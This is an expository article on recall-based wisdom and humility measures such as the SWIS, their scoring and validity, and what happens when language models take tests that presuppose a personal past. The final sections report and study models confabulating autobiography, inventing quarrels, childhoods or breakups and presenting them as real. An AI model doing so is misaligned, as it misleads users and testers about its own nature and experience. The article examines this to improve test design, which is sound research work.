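# Wisdom tests that ask for a remembered conflict, and what language models answer

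## How a wisdom test built on a remembered conflict works

Since the 1980s, psychologists have built interviews, questionnaires and rating schemes to measure wisdom. In one family of these tests, the respondent recalls a real disagreement, describes it, and then reports how they reasoned while it was going on. These tests were written for people, but researchers now also give psychological tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge collections of text to produce more text. A language model has no disagreement of its own to recall, so it may decline, reply that it has no such memory, or make up a story. If it makes up a story, the test still produces a score that looks like a person's. To judge what that score is worth, readers need to know how the test works and where it relies on memory.

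### Wise reasoning, and what it means to measure it

Many psychologists study wisdom as "wise reasoning", a set of ways of thinking through a hard social problem. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of wisdom, which includes learning, experience, kindness, and good advice. Wise reasoning has five facets: admitting the limits of one's knowledge, expecting change, taking other people's perspectives, seeking compromise, and taking an outsider's view of the situation.

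*Wise reasoning*, a handbook chapter by Oakes, Brienza and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a letter to an advice columnist. Around election time, the writer's husband likes to show visiting friends his favorite political clips. The friends watch out of politeness, she leaves the room, and he refuses to stop. She asks how to persuade him. Someone reasoning wisely in her place would recognize that she does not really know why he does it and that he may not always behave like this. She would consider how the evening looks to him and to the friends, and whether some arrangement could suit them all. She would also take an outsider's view by asking what a stranger would make of the scene, including her own irritation.

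None of this determines what she should do, and Oakes and colleagues state that wise reasoning does not single out one solution. The tests therefore score how a person thinks about the problem, not what they decide. For the same reason, psychologists distinguish wise reasoning from intelligence. Formal logic works well on problems with clear goals and complete information, but quarrels between friends rarely have either.

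Wise reasoning is a construct, meaning a psychological quality that a test is designed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer it from a transcript or from ticked boxes on a questionnaire. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. It depends on how the score is interpreted and who took the test, so a questionnaire can have good validity for Canadian students and none for another group.

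*Measuring Wisdom* (Glück, 2017) reviews several kinds of validity evidence for the main wisdom tests: whether the questions cover the whole construct, whether scores rise and fall with other qualities that ought to accompany wisdom, such as openness to experience, whether people nominated as wise by others score higher, and whether the test situation resembles the real situations in which wisdom matters. The last of these causes the most trouble. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) points out that wisdom shows itself in rare, difficult and emotionally challenging situations, which nobody can stage for a test. It adds that wisdom varies from one situation to the next and includes humility, which may distort self-reports. Asking for a remembered conflict is one way around the staging problem, because the person has already lived through the situation.

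### Three ways of measuring it

The oldest method in use is the observer rating, in which trained raters score what a respondent said or wrote. The best-known example is the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Paul Baltes and his coworkers developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Respondents think aloud about a hypothetical dilemma, and raters score the transcript. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) used a problem about people who look back and realize that they have not achieved what they once wanted. Ten trained students scored the answers on a 7-point scale, with two students assigned to each of five criteria: factual knowledge, knowledge of what one can do, attention to life circumstances, acceptance of differing values, and handling of uncertainty. Igor Grossmann's group at the University of Waterloo similarly gives respondents stories about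 conflicts and asks what will happen next, why, and what the people involved should do. The method shows how people reason about a concrete situation, and respondents do not grade themselves. But it is slow and expensive, and Oakes and colleagues note that a new kind of situation often needs a new coding scheme, which makes scores hard to compare across studies.

A much cheaper test is the global self-report scale, a questionnaire about what the respondent is generally like, tied to no particular event. It contains statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem." The three most common ones for wisdom are the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory. For each statement, the respondent has to summarize years of behavior in one answer, and wisdom is a flattering quality to claim. Wisdom also includes self-criticism,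 so an unwise person may claim more of it than a wise person who is keenly aware of their own failings. When Glück compared these scales with the Berlin task, scores on the three questionnaires fell almost entirely in the upper half of the possible range, while scores from the Berlin raters fell in the lower half. It seems far more likely that people are poor judges of their own wisdom than that wisdom is very common and the raters were harsh.

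In a recall-based measure, respondents recall a specific event from their own life and answer questions about it. In the interview that Judith Glück and Susan Bluck developed, respondents tell the story of a difficult event from their past, and trained raters score the transcript. In the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS), respondents rate themselves, but only on what they did during the one event. The SWIS is meant to be as concrete as an interview while taking no more effort than a questionnaire.

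The choice among these methods matters because two wisdom tests can rank the same people quite differently. Glück reports a comparison in which raters scored interviews with the same 94 people according to several definitions of wisdom. The ratings had an average correlation of .72 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so researchers who disagree about what wisdom is would mostly agree about who showed it in an interview. The same people also took four of the tests, the three questionnaires and the Berlin task. Scores on these tests correlated at only .25 to .30, except for two pairs of questionnaires, which correlated at .50 and .58. A report that a language model "scored high on wisdom" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test was used.

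### The SWIS, step by step

*Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, by Brienza, Kung and colleagues, introduced the SWIS with data from 4,463 people. The paper appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2018. Most participants were American adults recruited online. Others were students at Waterloo or came from a British recruitment site.

The respondent first recalls a difficult situation they had with another person in the past few months. Participants in some samples recalled a conflict with a workmate, and those in others recalled a conflict with a friend. The situation has to be a single conflict or disagreement, not a recurring problem, because the later questions refer to one occasion.

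The next step is event reconstruction. Before reaching any rating items, respondents answer questions about when, where, with whom and how the event happened, such as "Where were you at the time?" They also go back over what they thought and felt. The technique comes from survey research on everyday experience, where Daniel Kahneman, Norbert Schwarz and others had people reconstruct an episode in detail before rating it. The concrete cues are meant to bring back the particular episode. Without them, respondents tend to answer from a general picture of what they are like, which recall-based measures are designed to avoid.

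The reconstruction answers do not enter the score. A researcher can use them to study what kinds of conflict people chose, but the SWIS score comes entirely from the ratings that follow. A respondent could skip the reconstruction and still get a score, or describe an event that never took place without anyone being able to tell from the score.

Before the ratings, respondents read a reminder that their answers are anonymous and confidential, which should reduce the urge to look good. They then see the stem "While this situation was unfolding, I did the following" and rate 21 strategies from 1 (not at all) through 3 (somewhat) to 5 (very much). The strategies belong to the five facets of wise reasoning. One from each:

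- **Others' perspectives** (4 items): "Put myself in the other person's shoes"
- **Change, and the many ways a situation may unfold** (4 items): "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved"
- **Limits of one's knowledge** (4 items): "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect"
- **Compromise and resolution** (5 items): "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us"
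- **An outsider's view** (4 items): "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation"

Every item is in the past tense and completes a sentence about something the respondent did on one occasion. "I put myself in the other person's shoes" is therefore a claim about what the respondent did in that conflict, and it can be true or false. A respondent who wants to look good can still answer as if it were a question about whether perspective-taking is a good idea.

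The list began with 46 items covering seven aspects. Brienza and colleagues kept the items that varied together in the way their theory expected, then merged four of the aspects into two, which left five. They also dropped all nine reverse-coded items, the ones where agreement lowers the score, because people had answered them alike due to their negative wording, regardless of content. That choice is defensible, but agreement now raises the score on all 21 remaining items. A respondent who ticks 4 throughout gets a 4, and no one can tell from the ratings whether that person reasons wisely or habitually agrees.

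### Scoring one respondent

Suppose Dana fell out with a friend over how to split the bill for a shared holiday. Her ratings might look like this:

| Facet | Dana's ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.50 |
| Change | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3.00 |
| Limits of knowledge | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 2.00 |
| Compromise | 5, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 4.40 |
| Outsider's view | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 1.75 |

Averaging the five facet scores gives 14.65 / 5 = 2.93. Averaging all 21 ratings gives 63 / 21 = 3.00. The second figure is higher because compromise, Dana's strong point, has five items, while the other facets have four each. Averaging by facet first gives each facet the same weight.

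Brienza and colleagues computed the same five facet averages but combined them using principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted sum of several measurements that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. A facet's loading is its correlation with that sum. In the online samples that recalled a conflict with a friend, the loadings were .82 for others' perspectives, .72 for change, .81 for limits of knowledge, .82 for compromise and .60 for the outsider's view, which therefore counts for noticeably less than the rest.

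To place Dana on the component, one first converts each of her facet averages into a distance from the sample's average, in standard deviations. The sample figures here are invented for the sake of easy arithmetic: a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on every facet. Dana's distances are then 0.5, 0, −1, 1.4 and −1.25. Multiply each distance by its loading, add up, and divide by the sum of the squared loadings (2.88), which puts the result back on a scale with a standard deviation of 1:

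(0.82 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0 − 0.81 × 1 + 0.82 × 1.4 − 0.60 × 1.25) / 2.88 ≈ 0.00

Because her worst facet counts least, Dana is exactly at the sample average, whereas her plain facet average of 2.93 put her slightly below it.

The difference hardly matters for people. Brienza and colleagues repeated all their main analyses with plain item averages and got the same results. It matters more for a language model, because a component score only has meaning relative to the sample that produced the means and loadings. To compare samples that had answered different sets of items, the researchers went back to the average of the facet averages. Someone testing a single model has no sample. They could run the model a few hundred times and do a component analysis on the runs, but those scores would average zero by construction, whether the model's ratings were all near 5 or all near 1. The average of the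 five facet averages, on the original 1-to-5 scale, is the sensible score to report. Anyone who publishes a component score for a model should state whose data it is based on.

Each administration of the SWIS also covers only one conflict. People's scores vary considerably from one conflict to the next, and Glück repeats the scale developers' advice to sample two to five conflicts before drawing conclusions about a person.

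### Three disagreements and six questions

A newer test includes this repetition in its design. In *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) measure intellectual humility, which means recognizing that one's knowledge has limits and that one may be wrong. This is narrower than wise reasoning and overlaps heavily with its facet about the limits of one's knowledge. The test had to work online in the United States, in English and Spanish, and also in villages in rural Honduras, where many people have little schooling and find numerical rating scales difficult.

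Respondents recall three recent disagreements. They choose the first freely. For the other two, which come in random order, they recall one in which they turned out to be right and one in which they turned out to be wrong. The wording used is "difference of opinion" because some of the Hondurans in the early interviews were uncomfortable talking about disagreements. For each occasion, respondents reconstruct the event, including the time, the place, the other person, what was going on and what they were thinking.

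The respondent then answers six items about that occasion, each in two stages. They first answer yes or no to whether they did something, such as "Listened carefully to what the other person was saying." If they answer yes, they choose how much, "somewhat" or "very much," so each item has three possible levels. Other items cover whether the respondent found the other person worth listening to, thought about the reasons behind the difference, felt their own opinion was worth more, and tried to convince the other person.

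Those last two count against humility, so somebody who says yes to everything does not automatically get the top score, as they would in the SWIS. Rudnev and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates a general tendency to say yes separately from humility, and they take the humility score from what is left. Simply summing a language model's answers therefore gives a different measure from the published score.

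In the study's English-language sample, people were paid $3 if they could think of only one situation, $5 for two, and $10 for completing everything. The researchers assumed that some people would not recall enough situations and gave them an honest way to say so. They also read the open-ended answers and removed 280 of 637 people for meaningless text, such as "Good study" in reply to a question about the person who had disagreed with them. This screening would presumably also remove a language model that declined to name an event. A model that wrote three tidy paragraphs about a dispute with a sister-in-law would pass, because the screening checks only whether the text describes an event, not whether the event happened.

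### Checking an instrument for questions that presuppose a life

In the SWIS and the humility instrument, the first instruction makes it clear that the test depends on memory. In other tests, this becomes clear only in the items. Anyone who wants to give a wisdom test to a model should therefore read the instructions, the stem and every item, and ask three questions. What must have happened to the respondent for a truthful answer to be possible? Does the answer sheet have an option for "this never happened to me"? If the respondent truthfully denies having had the experience, does that raise the score, lower it, or make it impossible to calculate?

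| Instrument | Respondent's task | What it presupposes | Result for a respondent with no past |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIS | Rate 21 strategies they used in one recent conflict | The conflict | No truthful rating; even "not at all" describes conduct in an event |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Agree or disagree that they have overcome many painful events | A history of hardship | Denial lowers the score |
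| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Agree or disagree that they feel cheated when looking back on what has happened to them | A past to look back on | Denial raises the score |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (original version) | Compare themselves now with five years ago | An earlier self | No truthful comparison |
| Interviews about wise moments | List occasions when they were wise, choose the wisest, recount it | At least one such occasion | The interview stops |

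On the tests in the middle rows, a model that truthfully reports having no past gets a lower wisdom score without anyone noticing the problem. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, for example, has 40 items with six response options each, and the score is the sum, so totals can run from 40 to 240. Eight items concern critical life experience, and Glück and colleagues found that all but one of them come down to having had a certain kind of experience, usually a hard one. Another eight concern reminiscing about one's own past. A model that truthfully chose "strongly disagree" for those seven experience items and these eight would score 75 points below one that strongly agreed with all 15.

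The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale errs in the opposite direction, by scoring the model too high. Many of its items are negative statements that give points for disagreement, such as "When I look back on what's happened to me, I feel cheated." Nothing has happened to the model in the sense the item intends, so "not true of myself" is a fair answer, and it receives full marks. The model gets these marks without doing what a person would have to do, which is to go through some disappointments without becoming bitter.

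Published scores on the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory could come from two quite different tasks, depending on the version used. In the ten-item form that Brienza and colleagues used, respondents compare themselves with how they were five years ago, using statements such as "I am more likely to engage in quiet contemplation." Glück and colleagues used a revised form, in which respondents agree or disagree with statements about the present, such as "My peace of mind is not easily upset." The revised form avoids the five-year comparison, but it is still unclear what peace of mind would mean for a model.

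Interviews about wise moments most explicitly require a memory. In *Making Things Better and Learning a Lesson*, Bluck and Glück (2004) gave each participant a sheet with 15 numbered lines and two minutes to note situations in which they had said, done or thought something wise. Participants then talked about the situation in which they had been wisest, and the interviewer asked in what way it had been wise unless they had already explained this. Of the 92 people who began, six could not remember a wise event. The researchers did not press them for one and analyzed the other 86. This is a reasonable precedent for counting a model's answer "I have no such memory" as a missing case rather than scoring it zero.

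Whether a test uses trained raters doesn't show whether it requires a personal past. The Bremen and Berlin wisdom paradigms both use trained raters, but in the Bremen one, as Glück describes it, participants have to talk about themselves as a friend, including their typical behavior, their strengths and weaknesses, and their reasons for acting as they do. Many items are also hard to classify. "I can be comfortable with all kinds of people" mentions no event, but a person answers it by summing up a lifetime of meeting people. For a model, one could perhaps read it as a claim about how its replies differ from user to user, and check that against transcripts. "Ignorance is bliss," from the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, is an opinion and requires no past. A tester can mark which items in a scale presuppose a personal past, then report how many there are and how the model answered them. Deleting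 those items is risky because the shortened scale is a different test, and the published human averages no longer apply to it.

### What a model has in place of memory

Autobiographical memory is memory of events in one's own life. When Dana answers "Where were you at the time?", she relies on a trace the event left in her memory, which may contain errors or be recalled wrongly. A language model has three other things to draw on, and they differ a lot in how well they could support an answer to the same question.

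A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while an ordinary user talks to it. The model is trained on an enormous amount of text, including many accounts of quarrels among friends, relatives and colleagues, so it can produce a believable quarrel on request, with details such as the restaurant and the unpaid bill. But the quarrels in the text happened to other people or to characters in novels. Later stages of training put the model through conversations and tasks of its own, which also change the weights. These changes shift how the model tends to respond, but they don't leave a dated record of an episode that it could look up if asked what happened and when.

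The context window is the text a model can read while it produces an answer, including instructions from the company or the tester, the conversation so far, and any pasted documents. This text can include a real record of a conflict. If a user and a model argued about a translation twenty messages ago, the argument is still in the window, and anyone can check the model's account against it. But the record lasts only as long as the session. If a tester pastes the SWIS into a new session, the window contains only the SWIS and perhaps some standing instructions, so there is no conflict in it for the model to report.

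Some products also save notes, summaries or whole transcripts of earlier sessions, and later place some of them in the context window of a new conversation. Of the three, this comes closest to memory over weeks or months, and a stored record could in principle include a disagreement with the user. The model reads the record afresh each time, which is more like reading a diary than remembering. The record is often partial and mostly about the user. A tester can usually switch the feature off or inspect what it has stored.

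"We gave the SWIS to a model" is therefore an incomplete description of a test. Readers also need to know whether the session was fresh, whether stored records were on, what the standing instructions contained, and what persona the model had. The persona is the character that the model's text presents as its speaker, and either training or a prompt can set it. For example, a prompt can tell the model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse from Leeds, who may well have had a row with her ward manager. That row is part of the character's history, and the ratings describe what she did in it.

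If the context window holds no conflict and the prompt has supplied no character, any specific event in the answer comes from the model's weights, assembled from patterns in other people's stories. Such an answer is usually called confabulation, which means a fluent false account given without any evident intent to deceive. Neurologists and psychiatrists first used the term for patients with severe memory loss, for example from Korsakoff's syndrome, who filled the gaps with events that had not happened and appeared to believe in them. Applying the term to a model does not require that the model believes anything. The term fits when a tester asks about something that really happened and the model presents an invented event as real. If the tester asks for a made-up conflict, the answer is openly fiction and does not count as confabulation.

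## What the remembered event adds to the score

The SWIS and global self-report scales both ask respondents to rate statements by choosing a number, but the designers of recall-based measures argue that people use different information to choose it. Rudnev and colleagues use intellectual humility as an example. To answer a global item without bias, a respondent would have to recall every occasion on which they met conflicting evidence, judge how humble they were each time, and combine those judgments into one number. Nobody does this while filling in a questionnaire. People take shortcuts instead, such as asking themselves which answer seems appropriate, or thinking of the times they did change their minds. They mostly report their picture of themselves, which tends to be flattering.

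In the event reconstruction, Brienza and colleagues ask questions such as "Where were you at the time?", whose answers don't depend on self-image. They also ask how the conflict unfolded rather than why it happened, because earlier research had linked "how" descriptions to more concrete reliving. If Dana has just recalled shouting at her friend across a car park, she will find it harder to tick 5 for "Put myself in the other person's shoes" than she would to call herself an understanding person in answer to a general question.

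### Correlations with flattering answers

If the designers are right, people who generally flatter themselves should score higher on global scales, but hardly higher on the SWIS. Brienza and colleagues tested this on about 700 American adults with two 20-item scales. One measures self-deception, or overconfidence in oneself, with items like "I never regret my decisions." The other measures impression management, the habit of overreporting good behavior and underreporting bad, with items like "I never cover up my mistakes." Few people could truthfully agree strongly with many of these, so each extreme answer adds a point. The researchers also measured the "bias blind spot", the belief that other people are more prone to self-serving bias than you are. Everyone took the SWIS, and about 240 people took each of the three global wisdom scales.

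| Wisdom score | Self-deception | Impression management | Bias blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | .17 | .22 | .25 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | .36 | .40 | .18 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | .23 | .24 | .19 |
| SWIS | −.05 | .07 | −.01 |
| SWIS-like items about general tendencies (students) | .17 | .30 | not measured |

Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of variation they have in common. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale shares 16% of its variation with impression management, while the SWIS shares 0.5%.

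Two other results support this. In a sample of 300 people, mostly from Britain and North America, respondents averaged 3.48 out of 5 on a short global wisdom scale, but 2.94 and 3.01 on the SWIS for two conflicts. The scales use different items, so this gap is only suggestive. The pattern of blame is stronger evidence. People with higher global scores tended to blame themselves less for the conflict they recalled, whereas people with higher SWIS scores tended to accept more responsibility, which someone mainly trying to look good would be unlikely to do.

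A random number would also have a near-zero correlation with bias, but the SWIS predicts some things that a random number would not. Among 261 people who played a version of the prisoner's dilemma about overfishing, those with higher SWIS scores were somewhat more likely to cooperate (a correlation of .17), although no money depended on the choice. SWIS ratings of reasoning about a political conflict also agreed modestly with the scores that trained raters gave to the same people's written answers.

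SWIS scores also reflect some self-flattery. The compromise facet correlated at .13 with impression management, perhaps because "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" describes obviously good behavior.

### Whether the event or the items made the difference

The SWIS differs from the global scales in its items as well as in its use of an event. To separate the two effects, Brienza and colleagues rewrote some SWIS items as general tendencies, for example "I keep an eye out for ways things might change over time." They took two items from each of the seven original aspects and dropped one that did not fit the others, which left 13. This version correlated with self-deception at .17 and with impression management at .30, much like the established global scales. They concluded that the lower bias of the SWIS comes from the concrete situation and the event reconstruction, not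 from the particular items.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a lot changed besides the event:

- The reworded scale went to 501 Waterloo students with an average age of 20. The SWIS figures come from American adults recruited online, with an average age of 33. No group of students took both the SWIS and the bias scales.
- The students answered 13 items, on a 6-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The adults answered 21, on a 5-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".
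- The students' bias measure was much shorter, with five self-deception items and three impression-management items instead of 20 of each.
- SWIS respondents read a reminder that their answers were anonymous. The paper mentions no such reminder for the reworded scale.

The gap between .07 and .30 is about four standard errors wide, so chance is not a good explanation. The shorter bias measure probably doesn't explain it either. Short scales tend to be noisier, and noise pulls correlations toward zero, so the students' .30 may even be an underestimate. I am more worried about the measure's answer format than its length.

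Students rate their agreement with both the bias items and the reworded wisdom items, so a student who tends to tick "strongly agree" could score high on both for that reason alone. On the SWIS, respondents rate how much they did something, so this habit is less likely to produce a correlation.

The number of occasions matters too. A global score is meant to cover a person's whole life, while a SWIS score covers one conflict and therefore contains a lot of variation that is specific to that conflict. This dilutes its correlation with any general trait, including a tendency to flatter oneself. The expected correlation is the undiluted one multiplied by the square root of the correlation between two conflicts recalled by the same person. Brienza and colleagues have two estimates of the latter, .29 and .48. Starting from the students' .30 for impression management:

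0.30 × √0.29 ≈ 0.16

0.30 × √0.48 ≈ 0.21

The observed figure was .07. The SWIS covers only one occasion, and that alone could explain roughly half of the drop from .30. Honest recall or the other differences between the two groups could explain the rest.

A better experiment would recruit everyone from the same pool and randomly assign them to the SWIS or to all 21 items reworded, with the same response scale, reminder and full bias measure. A third group could recall a conflict but skip the event reconstruction, since the published comparison can't show whether the "where" and "when" questions add anything. A fourth group could make up a conflict and rate their imagined behavior in it. This group matters most for judging a language model's score, because comparing a remembered event with a general tendency does not show whether the benefit comes from remembering or from thinking about something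 specific.

The humility study, which used a different instrument, offers partial support. In its English-language sample of 357 people, Rudnev and colleagues separated out the general tendency to say yes. The remaining humility scores were almost uncorrelated (−.01) with social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good. The tendency to say yes correlated with social desirability at .18, and with the SWIS facets at .23 to .32 when both concerned the same event. Some of what looks like wise reasoning on the SWIS is therefore probably a habit of agreeing.

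### How much the score changes with the event

In one sitting, Brienza and colleagues had 300 people rate a conflict on the SWIS, solve four anagrams, and then rate another conflict with a different kind of person, such as a relative instead of a friend. The two scores correlated at only .29. If people had answered from their self-image, which changes little in half an hour, the scores should have been nearly the same. The low correlation is some of the best evidence that respondents are reporting on the event.

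The results over a longer period are harder to interpret. When 290 people took the SWIS again after at least two years, their two scores correlated at .48, about the same as the .42 to .54 for the global scales. A test of single events ought to be less stable than a test of general self-image, so the similar correlations seem to count against the SWIS's design, but the comparison is imprecise. Only about 40 people repeated each global scale, and with so few people a correlation of .42 is compatible with anything from about .13 to .64. Brienza and colleagues also point out that people were free to choose their conflict both times. Someone who picked similar quarrels would get similar scores, which would inflate the .48.

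These figures also show how many conflicts a tester needs. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of conflicts required for an average score to reach a chosen reliability. For a reliability of .70, and a correlation *r* between conflicts, it is:

0.70 × (1 − *r*) / (0.30 × *r*)

This gives 2.5 conflicts if *r* is .48 and 5.7 if *r* is .29, which round up to three similar conflicts or six different ones. Brienza and colleagues suggest three conflicts of at least two types as a compromise. If *r* is .29, three conflicts give a reliability of about .55, which is fine for comparing groups but poor for ranking individuals.

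Rudnev and colleagues had each person recall three disagreements, so they could estimate how much of the variation in humility was within persons, from one disagreement to another, rather than between persons. After correction for measurement error, the within-person share was 74% in the English-language US sample and 81% in the Spanish-language one. The paper's discussion gives this range for every sample, but the Honduran share was 56% according to its own figures. In all three samples, people reported more humility when they had turned out to be wrong than when they had turned out to be right.

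In the same study, people's overall humility across the three disagreements correlated at only .28 with a widely used questionnaire on general intellectual humility and at .12 with one on general humility. When the humility measure and the SWIS concerned the same disagreement, humility correlated with the SWIS facets at .13 to .53, most strongly with considering other viewpoints. These correlations did not appear when the humility score came from a different disagreement. A wish to give consistent answers may have strengthened the correlations for the shared event, but respondents were evidently not describing one fixed self-image throughout.

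Longer studies also found that wise reasoning varies within a person. Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise Reasoning in the Face of Everyday Life Challenges*, had people keep a diary of daily challenges. They found substantial variation, and people reasoned more wisely about social problems than about nonsocial ones. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, followed 499 North American adults for a year and used event reconstruction to collect their reflections on bad experiences. The participants' use of four features of wise reasoning was less stable over time than their personality traits or well-being.

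Smith and colleagues also question combining the features into one score. A model that treated the features as distinct but connected fitted the data better than models with a single underlying quality. The features were also related differently within a person over time than across people. A tester who reports a SWIS average should therefore also report the five facet scores.

This variation doesn't prove that the reports are accurate, because a respondent who made up a new quarrel each time could also produce varying scores.

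### How well people reconstruct an event

One objection is that people also reconstruct what they remember, so a person's recall differs less from a model's invention than it seems to. People rebuild a past episode from incomplete traces and fill the gaps with general knowledge, including beliefs about what they are like. Dana may "remember" considering her friend's point of view because she thinks of herself as someone who does.

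Researchers can test how far people's reconstructed accounts differ from what they said at the time. Most of this work concerns the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Researchers usually compare these ratings with reports from experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel right then.

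*Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments, Daily Diaries* (Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods in 90 adults aged 50 or over. Participants answered six phone prompts a day for a week and reconstructed one day. For average levels of happiness and sadness, reconstruction correlated with the other methods at .74 or higher. The correlations were .38 to .54 for how much a person's feelings varied, and .03 to .41 for finer patterns, such as how long a feeling lingered. Some of the disagreement must come from comparing one day with a week. An earlier comparison in 94 working women, summarized in *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect*, found correlations of .58 to .90 after adjusting for measurement error.

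A stricter test compares reports of the same moments. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method* reports two such studies, in which agreement varied considerably with what the researchers compared. Reconstruction can also change the answer to a research question. *Just how miserable is work?*, a meta-analysis, compared people's feelings at work and outside it. In studies that collected reports in real time, positive feelings were slightly stronger at work, by a standardized difference of .09 that was not statistically significant. In day reconstruction studies, they were clearly weaker at work, by .33. The belief that work is a chore may partly shape how people remember a working day. However, the two sets of studies covered different people, and the contrast between methods became significant only after the researchers excluded an outlier.

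So people can reconstruct the broad outline of an episode fairly well, but its details less well. This partly answers the objection, because human recall draws on a record of the event as well as guesswork. How much that record contributes to a SWIS score is less certain. These comparisons are about feelings, mostly from the day before, whereas the SWIS asks about reasoning during a conflict that may be months old. Reports made at the time are also self-reports, so agreement with them does not prove that either report is true.

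### Choosing the event, and checking the report

Respondents also choose which event to report, and their choice can change the result. In Honduras, women reported slightly less humility than men. Women more often recalled disagreements with people of lower status, such as their children, while men more often recalled ones with friends, colleagues or bosses. Both women and men tended to report more humility toward someone of higher status. Once Rudnev and colleagues accounted for the other person's status, the difference between women and men was no longer statistically significant.

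A tester can reduce this problem but not remove it. Asking for the most recent disagreement gives the respondent less choice than asking for any disagreement, and asking for one in which the respondent was wrong makes it harder to pick only flattering ones. The event reconstruction also helps because it records who the other person was. Without that information, the researchers could have mistaken a difference in the events for a difference between women and men.

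The hardest objection to answer is that nobody checks the reports. Neither research team verified that the conflicts took place or that respondents behaved as they said. Both teams suggest adding ratings from other people, and Rudnev and colleagues mention the other person in the exchange. Such a check is possible in principle, since Dana's friend was there and could say whether Dana ever asked for her side of the story. An unchecked report is weak evidence, but it is still a report about something that happened.

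### What the method needs in order to work

The case for recall-based measures rests on several conditions. People meet them imperfectly. A language model in a fresh session, with no character supplied by a prompt and no stored records, fails the first, and the others then fail with it:

1. An event happened, and the respondent took part in it. Without one, "I did the following" has nothing to refer to.
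2. The respondent has some access to that event, beyond a general idea of what they are like. For people this is a partial and sometimes mistaken memory. For a model it would have to be a record in the context window.
3. The report could be wrong. If Dana ticks 5 for taking her friend's perspective, what she actually did can make that rating false, even if nobody ever finds out. If a model invents a quarrel and ticks 5, no past conduct exists that could contradict it.
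4. The respondent reports on several events, if the tester wants to describe the respondent and not just one episode. Running the test many times does not meet this condition if each run produces another invented event.

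## What language models answer when asked about their own past

No published study seems to have given the SWIS, or any other recall-based wisdom measure, to a language model. The closest is a proposal in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) to start from the tasks that measure wise reasoning in people, write new and more detailed scenarios, and have human raters or other models score the answers. That plan would not ask the model for a memory. Evidence about how a model would handle a recall prompt has to come from related tasks, in which researchers asked models about their childhoods, invited them to swap experiences with a user, or told them to write a diary.

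A recall-based measure puts more pressure on a model to invent a past than most of these tasks do. Event reconstruction questions, such as "Who was involved in this situation?" in *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China*, presuppose that the conflict happened. If a model accepts that premise in the first question, it has to invent a time, a place and an opponent to answer the rest, and each detail makes the story look more like a memory.

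### Sorting the answers

A tester needs to sort the answers before averaging any ratings. Five categories cover most possible answers. The sample answers are illustrations, not test results.

| Answer | Coding rule | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gives no event and no ratings | "I'm not able to complete this questionnaire." |
| No such past, then a hypothetical | States that the model has had no such conflict; any event is openly imaginary | "I'm an AI, so I have no friends to fall out with. If I imagine a quarrel over a bill, I'd start by asking how it looked to her." |
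| Invented human event | Presents as real an event that would require a human life | "Last month my sister and I argued in her kitchen about who should look after Dad." |
| Event from work with users | Presents as real a disagreement that a chatbot could have had | "A user and I disagreed last week about how blunt his cover letter should be." |
| Ratings alone | Rates the items without naming an event or denying that there was one | "4, 4, 5, 3, 4, ..." |

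An event from work with users needs a second check. Chatbots do disagree with users about cover letters, but unless the context window holds a record of this disagreement, the cover letter is as much an invention as the kitchen. The coder should note whether there is such a record. (A model can also misreport something it really did, which is a separate problem.)

Some answers will fit two categories. A model might write that it is an AI without friends and then describe a clash with "a colleague" over a deadline. The tester should code the event that the ratings refer to, so this answer counts as an invented human event even though its first sentence is true. If the prompt assigned a character, such as the nurse from Leeds, the quarrel is part of that character's story, and the tester should count those runs separately.

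Testers can produce the "ratings alone" category themselves by asking only for numbers. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) discusses a questionnaire study in which the researchers restricted some models to numbers from the response scale. This gave them complete data but hid what those models would have written without the restriction. Under the same restriction on the SWIS, a model would return 21 numbers whether it would otherwise have refused, given an honest disclaimer or described an imaginary sister.

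### Invented autobiography in conversation

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) reports the most direct figures. In its experiment, a user described something they had lived through and asked the model to respond in kind. On about 40% of turns, the model made up a past of its own, including pets, a working-class childhood with a particular mother, and a recent breakup.

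Chen then changed the instructions. With a plain assistant prompt, the rate was 22%. Adding an instruction that the model had no past lowered the rate from 39% to 1%. Adding an unrelated rule did not have this effect, so the drop came from the instruction's content.

The 39% refers to the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its reply. The rate in the replies was 36%, so a tester who could see only the replies would have missed little.

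An earlier attempt by Chen found that the model invented a past at a rate of roughly zero. The users in those conversations relied on the model more and more heavily, but did not invite it to share anything about itself. A tester could run hundreds of such conversations and wrongly conclude that the model never invents a past.

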